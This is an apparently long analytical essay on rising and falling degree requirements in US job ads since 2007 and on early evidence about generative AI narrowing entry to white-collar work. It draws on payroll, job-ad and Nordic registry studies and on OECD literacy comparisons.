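Modestino, Burke and colleagues (2023), in *No Longer Qualified?*, looked for this in about 200 million ads from 2007 to 2019. They divided the labour market into 94 occupations. The average increase in degree requirements between 2007 and 2010 was 10.8 points, and they treated an occupation as affected only if its increase was larger than that:

| Group | Occupations | Examples |
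|---|---|---|
| No significant rise | 61 | Construction and factory work |
| Temporary rise | 18 | Legal support staff |
| Persistent rise | 15 | Lawyers, financial specialists, marketing managers |

The word "temporary" is misleading because it applies to any occupation that reversed more than 10% of its increase. If 20% of an occupation's ads required a degree in 2007, 32% in 2010 and 30% in 2019, the rise would count as temporary although five-sixths of it remained.

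Requests for software skills distinguish the groups better. During the recession, employers in both affected groups asked for more of these skills. Between 2010 and 2013, the occupations with a temporary rise lost more than half of that increase, but employers in the persistent group kept asking for more. Requests for customer-database software, for instance, rose by almost eight points in ads for marketing and sales managers. Median pay also rose faster in the persistent group, mostly because of gains among the better paid, so employers seem to have been willing to pay for what they asked for.

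During the recession, the rises in degree requirements and software requirements had a correlation of 0.58 across occupations, so one statistically accounts for about a third of the variation in the other. Degree courses do not teach most of this software, and employers in the persistent occupations listed more than 200 different programs on average in 2010. Modestino, Burke and colleagues suggest that employers treated the degree as a sign that someone could learn new software, which would make it partly a signal even where technology had changed the work.

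They also estimated how much the new requirements slowed hiring. Economists often measure mismatch, the hiring lost because vacancies and job seekers are in different occupations, with an index. Leaving out differences in how easily occupations fill their vacancies, it is

mismatch = 1 − Σ (vᵢ/v)^δ × (uᵢ/u)^(1−δ)

where vᵢ/v is occupation i's share of all vacancies, uᵢ/u is its share of unemployed workers, and δ measures how much hiring depends on vacancies rather than job seekers. If the two shares are equal in every occupation, the index is zero.

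The usual index treats each occupation as a single market, so it misses changes in the schooling employers want within an occupation. Modestino, Burke and colleagues split each of the 15 persistent occupations in two, grouping vacancies by whether they required a degree and workers by whether they had one. Suppose there is only one occupation, 30% of its unemployed workers have degrees, and δ is 0.5. If 30% of vacancies require a degree, the index is zero. If 60% do, it is 1 − √(0.6 × 0.3) − √(0.4 × 0.7), or about 0.05, meaning that about 5% of possible hires do not happen.

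Between 2010 and 2013, the usual index fell by nearly half, from 0.121 to 0.065, while the new one fell only from 0.203 to 0.179. This may help explain why hiring recovered so slowly, although most economists blamed weak demand. However, the new index assumes that employers never hire non-graduates for jobs whose ads require a degree, so it overstates the problem if they often do.

Modestino, Burke and colleagues grouped unemployed workers by their last occupation and counted how many had a job three months later. During the recession, people without degrees did worse than graduates in every group. By 2016, they were finding work faster than graduates if they came from occupations where degree requirements had risen temporarily or not at all. People without degrees from the 15 occupations where the rise persisted found work more slowly than graduates throughout the recovery. The figures do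 not show whether people who found work returned to their old occupation or took a worse job.

Unemployment fell to about 4% by 2018 even though most of the higher degree requirements remained. People found work overall, but it took longer for those who lacked degrees and came from occupations where requirements had risen.

### The degree reset

In 2022 the Burning Glass Institute, a research group that uses Lightcast's data, reported that employers had begun to reverse the rise in degree requirements, a change it called a "degree reset". It compared ads from 2017 with ads from 2019 to early 2021 and found that degree requirements fell materially between 2017 and 2019 in 46% of middle-skill occupations and 31% of high-skill ones. For example, the share of ads for insurance sales agents that required a degree fell from 62% to 41%.

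The institute called these declines structural because they began before the pandemic. In another 27% of occupations, requirements fell only after the pandemic began, and the institute considered those declines cyclical. Hospitals short of intensive care nurses, for instance, required a bachelor's degree in 35% of ads in 2019 and 23% in 2020, just as the Army lowered its requirements during a shortage in 1943.

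The structural cuts in degree requirements seem to conflict with Blair and Deming's finding that the same employers asked for degrees slightly more often in 2019 than in 2010. Both can be right if many of the less demanding ads came from employers who were new to online advertising. The number of ads for insurance agents rose by more than a third between 2017 and 2019, so the mix of firms may well have changed. Unemployment was also falling in those years, so even if employers did cut their requirements, a shortage of applicants might be part of the reason.

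When employers dropped a degree requirement, they tended to list more skills, such as writing, communication and attention to detail. This suggests that they had been using the degree as a proxy for these skills, and that the work had not become simpler.

Ads on Indeed show a similar decline. Its researchers hold the mix of job titles at 2019 levels, so that a hiring boom in restaurants does not register as a fall in requirements. The share of ads requiring at least a bachelor's degree fell from 20.4% in January 2019 to 17.8% in January 2024, with falls in 41 of 47 sectors. Indeed counts the lowest qualification an ad mentions, so an ad that prefers a degree but accepts a diploma is not counted as requiring a degree. This is one reason its figures are lower than Blair and Deming's.

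The decline has since stopped. The Indeed Hiring Lab reports that 19.3% of all ads required a degree in November 2025, up from 16.6% two years earlier. With the job mix held constant, the share rose from 18.5% in March 2024 to 18.6%. Indeed interprets this as employers raising requirements within jobs, but the increase is tiny. The adjusted figure is a twelve-month average, which lags behind recent changes, and it relies on a list of 2019 job titles that leaves out newer jobs, some of them in AI. Even so, most of the recent rise in the overall share seems to come from changes in which jobs employers advertised.

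### After employers drop the requirement

Dropping a degree requirement from job ads has had little effect on who gets hired. *Skills-Based Hiring* (Sigelman, Fuller and Martin, 2024) identified about 11,300 roles, each a particular occupation at a particular large firm, whose ads had stopped requiring a degree since 2014. The study used online career histories to track whom the firms hired before and after the change, and compared these roles with similar ones at similar firms. The share of hires without a degree rose by about 3.5 percentage points.

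In both periods, only 52% to 57% of the people hired into these roles had a degree, even while the ads required one.

The requirement had been dropped for 3.6% of roles. Multiplying 3.6% by 3.5% and by the 77 million hires that American employers make each year gives about 97,000 extra hires of people without degrees, fewer than one in 700 hires. In 2022 the Burning Glass Institute projected that the reset could open 1.4 million jobs to non-graduates within five years. At 97,000 a year, it would open about a third of that number over the same period.

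Sigelman and colleagues divided the firms into three groups. The 37% they call leaders, including Walmart, Apple and General Motors, hired 18% more people without degrees into these roles. Hiring hardly changed at another 45%, including Bank of America and Amazon. The remaining 18%, including Nike and Delta, hired more people without degrees at first and then returned to their old pattern. Because Sigelman and colleagues grouped the firms by results, some may have been classed as leaders by chance.

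They attribute the small effect to hiring managers, who compare candidates with one another and may still prefer the graduate. Some firms may also have dropped the degree requirement from their ads because they were already ignoring it. The firms where nothing changed had started with somewhat more non-graduates than the others.

Sigelman and colleagues estimate that non-graduates who moved into these roles earned about 25%, or $12,400 a year, more than in their previous job. They inferred pay from salary websites and job ads, though, and people who change jobs often get a rise anyway. About 58% of the non-graduates stayed for at least two years, compared with 48% of graduates in the same roles.

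Later evidence is similar. In a 2026 Gallup survey of 2,000 employers for the Lumina Foundation, described in BestColleges' *Employers Nix Degree Requirements, But Data Shows Most Still Value College*, 23% said they had removed degree requirements from some roles in the past three years. Rao, Weathers and Martin (2026), in *Credential Fluency*, studied more than 1,000 large employers and found that removing the requirement raised the share of hires with a non-degree credential, such as an industry certificate, by only two points. This measure differs from the 3.5 points because many people without degrees have no certificate either.

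Rao and colleagues want employers to rely more on certificates. That could help people who cannot afford four years of college, but it would replace one credential requirement with another. More than 1.1 million credentials were available in the United States by 2024, and Rao and colleagues acknowledge that employers struggle to tell which ones are useful.

### Technology, slack or habit

All three causes probably contributed to the increase of 10.8 points between 2007 and 2010. The surplus of applicants is the best measured. Modestino, Shoag and Ballance's estimates imply that this surplus raised requirements by two to three points, and perhaps more if national firms changed their ads everywhere at once.

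That part should have disappeared as unemployment fell. But Modestino, Burke and colleagues found that, on average, only about 10% of the increase, or one percentage point, had reversed by 2019. Some employers who raised requirements because applicants were plentiful seem to have kept them. Alternatively, growing use of software may have pushed requirements up while the surplus of applicants shrank.

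Technology is the most convincing explanation for rising degree requirements in the 15 occupations where software requirements and pay also rose. These were mostly professional and managerial jobs that already employed many graduates. It is much less convincing for office supervisors, whose employers listed the same skills whether or not they required a degree, or for the roles in which four in ten hires had no degree even though the ad required one. Pam Belcher, a human resources executive at the hospital company LifePoint Health, told Fuller and Raman that it is "just easy to slap on a B.A. requirement on a job posting."

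Differences between places also suggest that employers ask for degrees partly because graduates are available. After adjusting for the mix of job titles, employers required a degree in 22.4% of Indeed's ads in Washington, D.C., and 10.6% in Alaska. Nearly two-thirds of adults in Washington have a degree. Jobs with the same title may be more demanding there, but probably not by enough to explain why employers require degrees twice as often.

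None of these studies can show how much of the remaining seven or eight points came from technology and how much from habit. When Fuller and Raman surveyed managers about why graduates had moved into jobs that non-graduates also did, 57% mentioned a shortage of good candidates without degrees, 56% said the job had changed and 49% mentioned labour market conditions, such as the supply of graduates.

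Strong demand for labour seems to have helped people without degrees more than changes in the wording of job ads did. Unemployed non-graduates from most occupations had caught up with graduates by 2016, before the reset that the Burning Glass Institute describes. Those from the 15 occupations that kept the higher requirements had not caught up by 2019. The studies leave out young people without degrees who never got a first job in these occupations, and who may have lost the most.

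## Generative AI and entry to work, 2022–2026

Office workers had to learn the software that spread after 2007, and many employers took a degree as a sign that an applicant could learn it. ChatGPT, a generative AI chatbot that OpenAI released in November 2022, writes text and computer code from instructions in ordinary language. Generative AI could lower the requirements for entry to work by helping beginners do what used to take experience, but it could also raise them by doing the work that employers used to give beginners.

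### Help for beginners

Early studies suggested that generative AI could reduce the skill needed to do a job. In *Generative AI at Work* (2023), Erik Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond studied about 5,000 customer-support agents at a software company, which gave some agents earlier access to an AI assistant that suggested replies during chats. Agents who had the assistant resolved about 14% more problems per hour. New and less skilled agents improved by about a third, while the most experienced agents hardly improved. Agents with two months' experience and the assistant did as well as agents with more than six months' experience without it.

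In an experiment the same year, Shakked Noy and Whitney Zhang gave about 450 professionals short writing tasks and let half of them use ChatGPT. Those who used it finished about 40% faster and wrote better, and the gap between weak and strong writers narrowed.

Both studies measured people who already had the work, so they don't show whether employers would hire more beginners. In a hypothetical support centre that has to resolve 300 problems an hour, a veteran costs $24 an hour and resolves three problems, or $8 each, while a beginner costs $18 and resolves two, or $9 each. If an AI assistant raises the beginner's rate to 2.7 and doesn't change the veteran's, beginners cost $6.67 a problem, and the centre has a reason to employ 111 beginners instead of 100 veterans. But if the software can also resolve half the problems by itself, the centre needs only 56 beginners.

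The same tool can also affect two jobs in opposite ways. Autor and Thompson point out that basic coding is easy work for a senior software engineer but specialised work for a junior one, so a tool that writes basic code removes an easy task from the senior's job and a hard one from the junior's. In their expertise model, seniors' pay should then rise, while more people should qualify for junior jobs, raising employment in those jobs and lowering their pay.

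The effect on an occupation may also reverse over time. Amazon's inventory systems took over the parts of warehouse work that needed the most knowledge. The company now wants robots to replace more than half a million warehouse jobs in the coming decades, and Autor and Thompson expect the remaining jobs to be fewer, more technical and better paid.

### Young workers in exposed occupations

Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, used records from ADP, which runs payroll for firms with more than 26 million American workers. They followed the same firms, with 3.5 to 5 million full-time employees, from January 2021 to June 2026. They sorted occupations into five equal groups by exposure to AI, based on GPT-4's ratings of how far a language model could automate each occupation's tasks.

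They found no widespread loss of jobs. Between November 2022 and June 2026, employment at these firms grew by about 6%, and by about 4% in the most exposed fifth of occupations. But among workers aged 22 to 25, employment fell by about 11% in the two most exposed fifths and grew by about 10% in the other three.

For every 100 young workers in exposed occupations in 2022, there were 89 in 2026. If their number had grown as fast as the number of young workers in other occupations, there would have been 110. The shortfall is 21 out of 110, or 19%, up from 15% in July 2025.

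The shortfall came from fewer hires. Young workers in exposed occupations became less likely to leave their jobs after 2022. A worker aged 24 in November 2022 had turned 27 by June 2026 and left the age group, so the group shrinks if employers hire fewer newcomers, even if they dismiss nobody. Literacy also spread through newcomers replacing older workers, but in that case the newcomers had the advantage.

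The 19% figure overstates what young people as a whole lost, because it counts twice anyone who takes a less exposed job instead of an exposed one, as a loss in one group and a gain in the other. About 57 of every 100 young workers were in the exposed occupations in 2022. If three of them had found less exposed work instead, the exposed group would have shrunk to 54 and the other would have grown from 43 to 46. The shortfall would be more than 11%, although nobody was out of work. In fact, total employment of 22-to-25-year-olds in the sample fell by about 2%, while it grew in every older age group, with the largest rise, 11%, among those aged 35 to 40.

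The main evidence that AI is responsible comes from how people use it. Brynjolfsson and colleagues used data from Anthropic on whether people ask its chatbot, Claude, to do a task for them or to help them with it. Young people's employment fell in occupations where people mostly hand over the task, and this relationship weakened steadily with age. Their employment was flat or rising where people mostly use AI as a helper. Experienced workers gained in occupations that rely on knowledge learned through practice, while young workers lost ground in those that rely on knowledge from textbooks and written procedures. If AI is good at exactly what schools teach, staying in school longer protects new workers less than it used to.

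The evidence against this explanation comes partly from the same data. The table compares the change in employment in the most exposed fifth of occupations with the change in the least exposed fifth, before and after adjusting for the share of workers with a college degree. It uses firms with records going back to 2018:

| Age | Gap, no adjustment | Gap, adjusted for college share |
|---|---|---|
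| 22–25 | −17.9 points | −9.1 points |
| 26–30 | −4.8 points | −4.5 points |
| 31–34 | −1.4 points | −1.5 points |
| 35–40 | +0.1 points | +1.3 points |
| 41–49 | +3.1 points | 0.0 points |
| 50 and over | −0.9 points | −2.9 points |

Only the 17.9-point gap is clearly different from zero. After the adjustment, the gap for the youngest group halves, and its margin of error just includes zero. Graduates do much of the work that language models can do, so the gap may shrink because the adjustment removes part of AI's own effect. It may also shrink because firms cut back on hiring graduates for other reasons, but Brynjolfsson and colleagues found a similar divergence in jobs that do not require a degree, which counts against this explanation.

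They list two other problems. The gap between more and less exposed occupations moved before ChatGPT, especially during the pandemic, although it had returned to about its earlier level by November 2022. The gap is larger in the ADP sample, which overrepresents large firms, than in national surveys. In a summary of the revised paper, *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* (2026), they call their results descriptive and say that they cannot yet tell how much of the gap AI caused. The gap remains when they exclude technology firms or account for remote work or higher interest rates, and it kept growing long after interest rates peaked.

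Base pay hardly changed as employment fell. This does not fit Autor and Thompson's model, in which pay and employment move in opposite directions. It looks more like a fall in demand for beginners, though employers may also be slow to change starting salaries.

Seyed Hosseini and Guy Lichtinger (2025), in *Generative AI as Seniority-Biased Technological Change*, studied firms rather than occupations, using the résumés of some 65 million workers at more than 280,000 American firms from 2015 to 2025. They classed a firm as having adopted generative AI if it advertised for someone to integrate the technology into its work. They compared the change in junior and senior employment at these firms with the change at others.

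In an invented example, junior employment falls by 8% and senior employment grows by 4% at the adopting firms, a difference of 12 points. At other firms, junior employment falls by 1% and senior employment rises by 1%, a difference of two points. The remaining ten points are attributed to AI. The actual estimate was about 10% after six quarters, starting in early 2023, according to the economics blog Sex, Drugs and Economics (2025). As in the payroll data, fewer people entered junior jobs.

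A firm that recruits an AI integrator may already have been planning to reorganise, and might have cut junior posts anyway. Comparing juniors with seniors in the same firm controls for changes that affect both, but not for a plan to cut junior posts.

### Studies that find little effect

In *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*, Humlum and Vestergaard (2026) linked surveys of AI use to official records of pay and hours in Denmark, and compared people and workplaces that used chatbots with those that did not. They found no effect on earnings or hours two years after ChatGPT's release, and their estimates rule out effects above 2%. For an earlier version, *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects*, they surveyed 25,000 workers at 7,000 workplaces in 11 occupations exposed to AI. The finding of no effect also held for early-career jobs and for workplaces that had invested heavily in AI.

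Humlum and Vestergaard found changes in the work itself. Employers created tasks such as checking AI output and fitting AI into existing systems, and people who used chatbots moved into better-paid occupations slightly more often. Humlum and Vestergaard think technology changes work well before it affects pay.

*Has AI Widened Employment Gaps?* (Hernæs and Kostøl, 2026) uses data on every private-sector job in Norway. Between October 2022 and February 2026, employment grew by 0.1% in the occupations most exposed to AI and by 0.3% in the least exposed. Other researchers compared Norwegians aged 22 to 25 in more and less exposed occupations before and after ChatGPT's release, and found that AI was not yet displacing young job seekers (Norwegian SciTech News, *AI is not displacing young job seekers yet*, 2026). In 2025, 35% of Norwegian workers used generative AI at work, the highest share in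 Europe. If AI alone were enough to prevent people from getting entry-level work, Norway is one of the places where one would expect to see it.

In 2025, Martha Gimbel and colleagues at the Yale Budget Lab, a policy research centre, compared how quickly the mix of US occupations had changed since ChatGPT's release with how quickly it changed after office computers and the internet arrived. They found no discernible disruption. Brynjolfsson and colleagues cite the study as consistent with their own finding that AI has not caused widespread job losses.

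The American studies conflict less than they appear to. Workers aged 22 to 25 make up less than a tenth of the ADP sample, and a little over half of them were in exposed occupations. A shortfall of 21 for every 100 young workers in those occupations is at most about 1.2% of all jobs. A change of that size could easily fail to show up in an index of the whole occupational mix or in the unemployment rate.

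The Danish and Norwegian results are harder to explain. The Danish data end about two years after ChatGPT's release, before AI systems could carry out long tasks on their own, but the Norwegian data run to 2026. American workers, close to half of whom use AI, may have adopted it faster. American firms may also have been cutting back after hiring too many people in the pandemic, in which case AI would account for less of the gap. There is fairly strong evidence that entry to some American occupations has narrowed, but weaker evidence that AI caused most of the narrowing.

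### The missing white-collar hires

Employers outside the ADP sample also seem to be hiring fewer office workers. In November 2026 researchers from the Burning Glass Institute and RAISE US, which Gina Raimondo helped to found after serving as commerce secretary, estimated that the United States had 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs than it would have had on its pre-pandemic trend. *1m+ missing jobs* (Irwin and Brown, 2026) reports that white-collar employment had fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy added 4.4 million jobs. The researchers wrote that the missing workers were not being laid off but "not being hired in the first place."

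If the growth of 2005–19 had continued, there would be about 33.4 million white-collar jobs in 2026. The estimate of missing jobs is the difference between that figure and the actual 31.9 million. Employment in April 2023 must have been about 32.6 million, so employers never created some 800,000 of the missing jobs. Whether they would otherwise have done so depends on whether the earlier trend would have continued. Slower growth in the labour force would also have limited job growth, though not obviously in offices alone.

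The researchers accept that higher interest rates and the end of the pandemic hiring boom may explain part of the gap. The timing supports these explanations, because white-collar employment began to fall only five months after ChatGPT's release, when few firms could have reorganised around it. AI is a more plausible cause of the later decline.

The change in the entry-level share of job postings is small. In industries that use AI widely, the share in the year to June 2026 was 3% to 8% below its 2021–26 average. If that average was 20%, for example, the share would have been between 18.4% and 19.4%. In the economy as a whole, it hardly changed.

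Unemployment fell from 4.5% in November 2025 to 4.0% a year later, according to Carbonaro (2026) in *What the latest jobs report means for workers in 2027*. People without degrees, who have done badly in most of the changes since the 1970s, may have gained. Americans without college degrees were "Having One of the Best Job Markets in Years", according to a September 2026 Wall Street Journal headline listed in the Burning Glass Institute's *In the news*.

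That would reverse the usual pattern, because people who met the old requirement would have a harder time getting hired than people who did not. It also limits how far the literacy analogy applies here, since many of the young people missing from exposed jobs had the schooling employers had been demanding.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues found no rise in separations, but they cite a 2026 study of California that suggests higher layoff rates among college-educated workers in jobs exposed to AI. None of these studies follows the people who were laid off, as economists did for telephone operators, so it is too early to say what becomes of workers who lose a job in mid-career.

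### What employers ask for

Employers' demand for AI skills has risen quickly. Greathouse (2026), in *AI is breaking the career ladder. We need a career lattice*, reports that more than a third of entry-level jobs in a 2026 survey by the National Association of Colleges and Employers required them, nearly three times the share in autumn 2025. The McKinsey report *Workforce in motion* (Ramírez, Ellingrud and colleagues, 2026) estimates that American demand for AI fluency has grown elevenfold since 2022. Both increases start from a very low level, and "AI skills" can mean anything from building models to having used a chatbot.

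Some employers now ask beginners for things that beginners usually learn at work. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Entry-level work didn't disappear, PwC finds with 'seniorization.'*, describes an analysis by the accounting and consulting firm PwC. It found employers asking for judgment and leadership in entry-level ads, though the number of early-career postings was still growing. If AI drafts the memo, the employer needs someone who can tell whether the memo is right, and junior staff used to learn that by drafting memos. A firm that stops hiring juniors saves money now but may run short of experienced people in ten years. Each firm also has a reason to let its competitors do the training.

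*Skills or degree?* (Bone, González Ehlinger and Stephany, 2025), an Oxford Internet Institute study, analysed about 11 million British job ads from 2018 to mid-2024. Between 2018 and 2023, the share of ads for AI roles rose by 21%, and mentions of university requirements in those ads fell by 15%. AI skills were associated with 23% higher pay, a larger premium than for any degree except a doctorate, at 33%. The researchers conclude that employers who could not find enough people stopped insisting on degrees.

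*Degree Requirements are Dropping*, by Hatton and Milde for the job-data company Lightcast, examines American job ads. Among jobs that traditionally need a degree, the share of ads asking for one has fallen by about 14% since 2019. But ads that mention AI skills ask for a degree more often than those that do not in every field except community and social services, where the rates are level.

Both results can hold, because one compares AI jobs over time and the other compares AI jobs with other jobs. For example, the share of AI ads requiring a degree could fall by 15%, from 60% in 2018 to 51% in 2023, and still be higher than a 40% share among other ads. Hatton and Milde found the same direction of change in American computing jobs as in Britain. Degree requirements have fallen since 2019 for AI jobs and risen for the others.

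More than half of the jobs Lightcast counts as AI jobs are outside the technology industry. A hospital that wants a pharmacist who can use AI will still want a pharmacy degree. Hatton and Milde suggest that in other cases employers may have added the new skill to an old ad without reconsidering the rest of it. A degree earned before 2022 cannot have taught anyone to use ChatGPT, so an employer who asks for one as evidence of AI skills is using it as a signal that the applicant learns quickly.

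### How many people read better than a machine

The literacy analogy assumes that most people can learn whatever jobs require next. Stuart Elliott, writing in *Issues in Science and Technology*, proposed checking this by comparing how well computers and adults do on the same test.

The test, part of the OECD's survey of adult skills, uses everyday reading tasks at five levels of difficulty. In a Level 3 task, people look at a web page about making international phone calls and find out when to use a particular code. In a Level 4 task, they read short descriptions of books on genetically modified food and pick the one that criticises the arguments on both sides. Adults score at Level 3 if they answer Level 3 questions correctly about two-thirds of the time. They get more than 90% of Level 2 questions right but less than 30% of Level 4 questions.

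In 2012, half of working-age Americans scored at Level 2 or below, and only 12% reached Level 4 or 5. Results had fallen since a similar test in 1994. Three-quarters of American workers read every day at work.

In 2016, Elliott asked 11 computer scientists which of the questions existing AI techniques could answer, with about a year and up to $1 million for development. On average they put computers at about Level 2. He also calculated one upper limit by counting any question that at least three of them thought possible, and another by asking three of them about the next ten years. Both were close to Level 3. Computers could handle a question if searching for its keywords led to the answer, as with the phone code, but no keyword leads to the right book.

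Elliott's argument depends on what share of adults read better than the computer, not on whether it beats the best readers. A computer that reads at Level 1 threatens few jobs because few adults read that badly, but one at Level 3 threatens many because only one American in eight reads better. Workers who lose their reading tasks would have to move up to Level 4 or find work that relies on something other than reading.

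He thought moving most of them up to Level 4 was probably not feasible within a few decades. The table gives the share of adults at Level 4 or 5 in 2012:

| Country | All adults | Adults with a two-year degree or more |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 12% | 24% |
| Finland | 22% | 36% |
| Japan | 23% | 37% |

Even if every American adult read as well as Japanese graduates did, 63% would still fall short of Level 4. The level of reading that spread in Victorian England was much lower, since most people could learn it in a few years of school. Elliott adds that societies find it easier to lower the skill that work requires, as early factories did, than to raise it.

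His comparison now looks worse for people. The OECD repeated the exercise with a new panel in 2021 and published it in 2023 as *Is Education Losing the Race with Technology?* The experts judged that AI could answer about 80% of the reading questions, roughly 25 percentage points more than in 2016, and most expected it to manage the whole test by 2026.

Literacy among American adults has not improved. In the OECD's 2023 survey, about 28% of them scored at Level 1 or below, up from about 19% in 2017, and the share at Level 4 or 5 was still around one in eight.

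By 2026, AI models could compare long reports, notice where they disagree and explain the difference, a harder task than choosing a book from a list of descriptions. Already in 2025, according to a study that Brynjolfsson and colleagues cite, AI systems matched or outperformed industry professionals nearly half the time on a set of commercially valuable tasks. On a test like the OECD's, even the highest level no longer puts a worker beyond AI's abilities.

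Jobs require more than answering test questions. A worker who handles insurance claims, for example, also has to notice a missing document, phone the customer and take responsibility for a mistake. Elliott pointed out that firms can take decades to adopt a technology, although generative AI has spread unusually fast.

Defenders of the analogy could also answer that the next requirement is using AI rather than reading at Level 4. Using AI may be easy to learn, since people give instructions in ordinary language, and beginners gained most in the early studies. But employers want workers who can tell when an answer is wrong. Someone who cannot pick the right book from the descriptions can ask an AI to pick it, but has no good way to check the choice. Nearly everyone will therefore learn to give an AI instructions, and that skill will earn little. The scarce skill may be judgment about a subject,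 which takes years to acquire.

### When the machine meets the requirement too

AI, unlike a printing press, can do the reading itself. If machines can do whatever a new job requirement tests, meeting it no longer guarantees a living. Consider an assessor who earns $30 an hour and takes half an hour to summarise a claim, so each summary costs her employer $15. If an AI system produces an equally good summary for 50 cents, she can match that price only by accepting $1 an hour. Training that doubles her speed would raise that wage to $2.

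Autor and Thompson take this possibility seriously. Unlike earlier computers, AI learns from examples, so it may take over tasks whose steps nobody can write down. In one of their scenarios, new kinds of human expertise keep appearing, and the difficulty is moving people from old work to new. In the other, machines make human expertise worthless, and a country can no longer rely on wages to distribute income. Labour would no longer be scarce, though goods would still not be free. They call this "intolerable abundance", a phrase from the economist Herbert Simon.

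Many people expect workers displaced by AI to move into physical work. Elliott notes that farming once employed about 80% of workers and now employs a few percent, and that an economy can reorganise around whatever work is left. Ramírez and colleagues expect health care and construction to account for much of American job growth over the next decade. They estimate that about 11 million workers in declining occupations (range 6 to 16 million) may have to change occupation. Only one in seven could do so with little or no retraining, and about 85% of the growing jobs require a credential or certificate.

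Those figures come from a consultancy's model, but they support Scott Alexander's worry about the office manager who cannot become a nurse. Amazon's plans for its warehouses suggest that automation also threatens some physical work.

Personal contact is another common answer. Its supporters assume people will prefer a human teacher or carer, but Elliott thinks they overrate most people's social skills. Recognising a face or answering a direct request is easy, but computers can do that too. Calming an angry customer or handling a delicate negotiation is hard for machines, and also for many people. His argument is about ability, so it does not apply when people want a human even though a machine would do equally well, as a patient might want a nurse to hold their hand. Nobody knows how many jobs such preferences would support, or what they would pay.

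New tasks have replaced old ones before. Autor and Thompson point out that American statistical agencies did not recognise web designers before 1990 or data scientists before 2018, and call it a fallacy to assume that there is only so much new expertise to master. But they add that new expertise usually benefits people other than those displaced, and that displaced factory workers rarely became programmers. The Danish workers who now check AI output are doing new tasks, but so far they are too few to raise average earnings. AI might also learn new tasks soon after people invent them, whereas in earlier waves people kept their advantage in a new kind of work for years, because someone first had to build a machine to do it.

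The remaining answer is that demand could grow enough to create jobs. If AI doubles the output of each accountant and the price of accounts halves, firms need more accountants only if they buy more than twice as much accounting. Demand for some services might grow that much, such as legal advice that many people now cannot afford. Demand for bookkeeping probably did not when computers made it cheaper. Gene Sperling, who advised three Democratic presidents, wants governments to use the revenue from AI's productivity gains to create jobs in care, education and public services, according to Irwin and Brown. Strong demand has helped the workers employers hire last before, as in 1943 and 1965, but employers then had no machine that could take those workers' place.

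Figures from late 2026 are mixed on demand for workers. American job openings rose from 4% of all jobs in December 2025 to 4.6% in October, led by finance and professional services, two of the industries most exposed to AI (Irwin 2026, *White-collar opportunities drive job openings*). But the hiring rate did not rise with them, and AI has made job ads easier to write, so employers may be posting more jobs they have little intention of filling. Carbonaro reports that hourly pay in November was 3.0% higher than a year earlier, while inflation was close to 4%. One would expect faster pay growth if employers were competing hard for workers.
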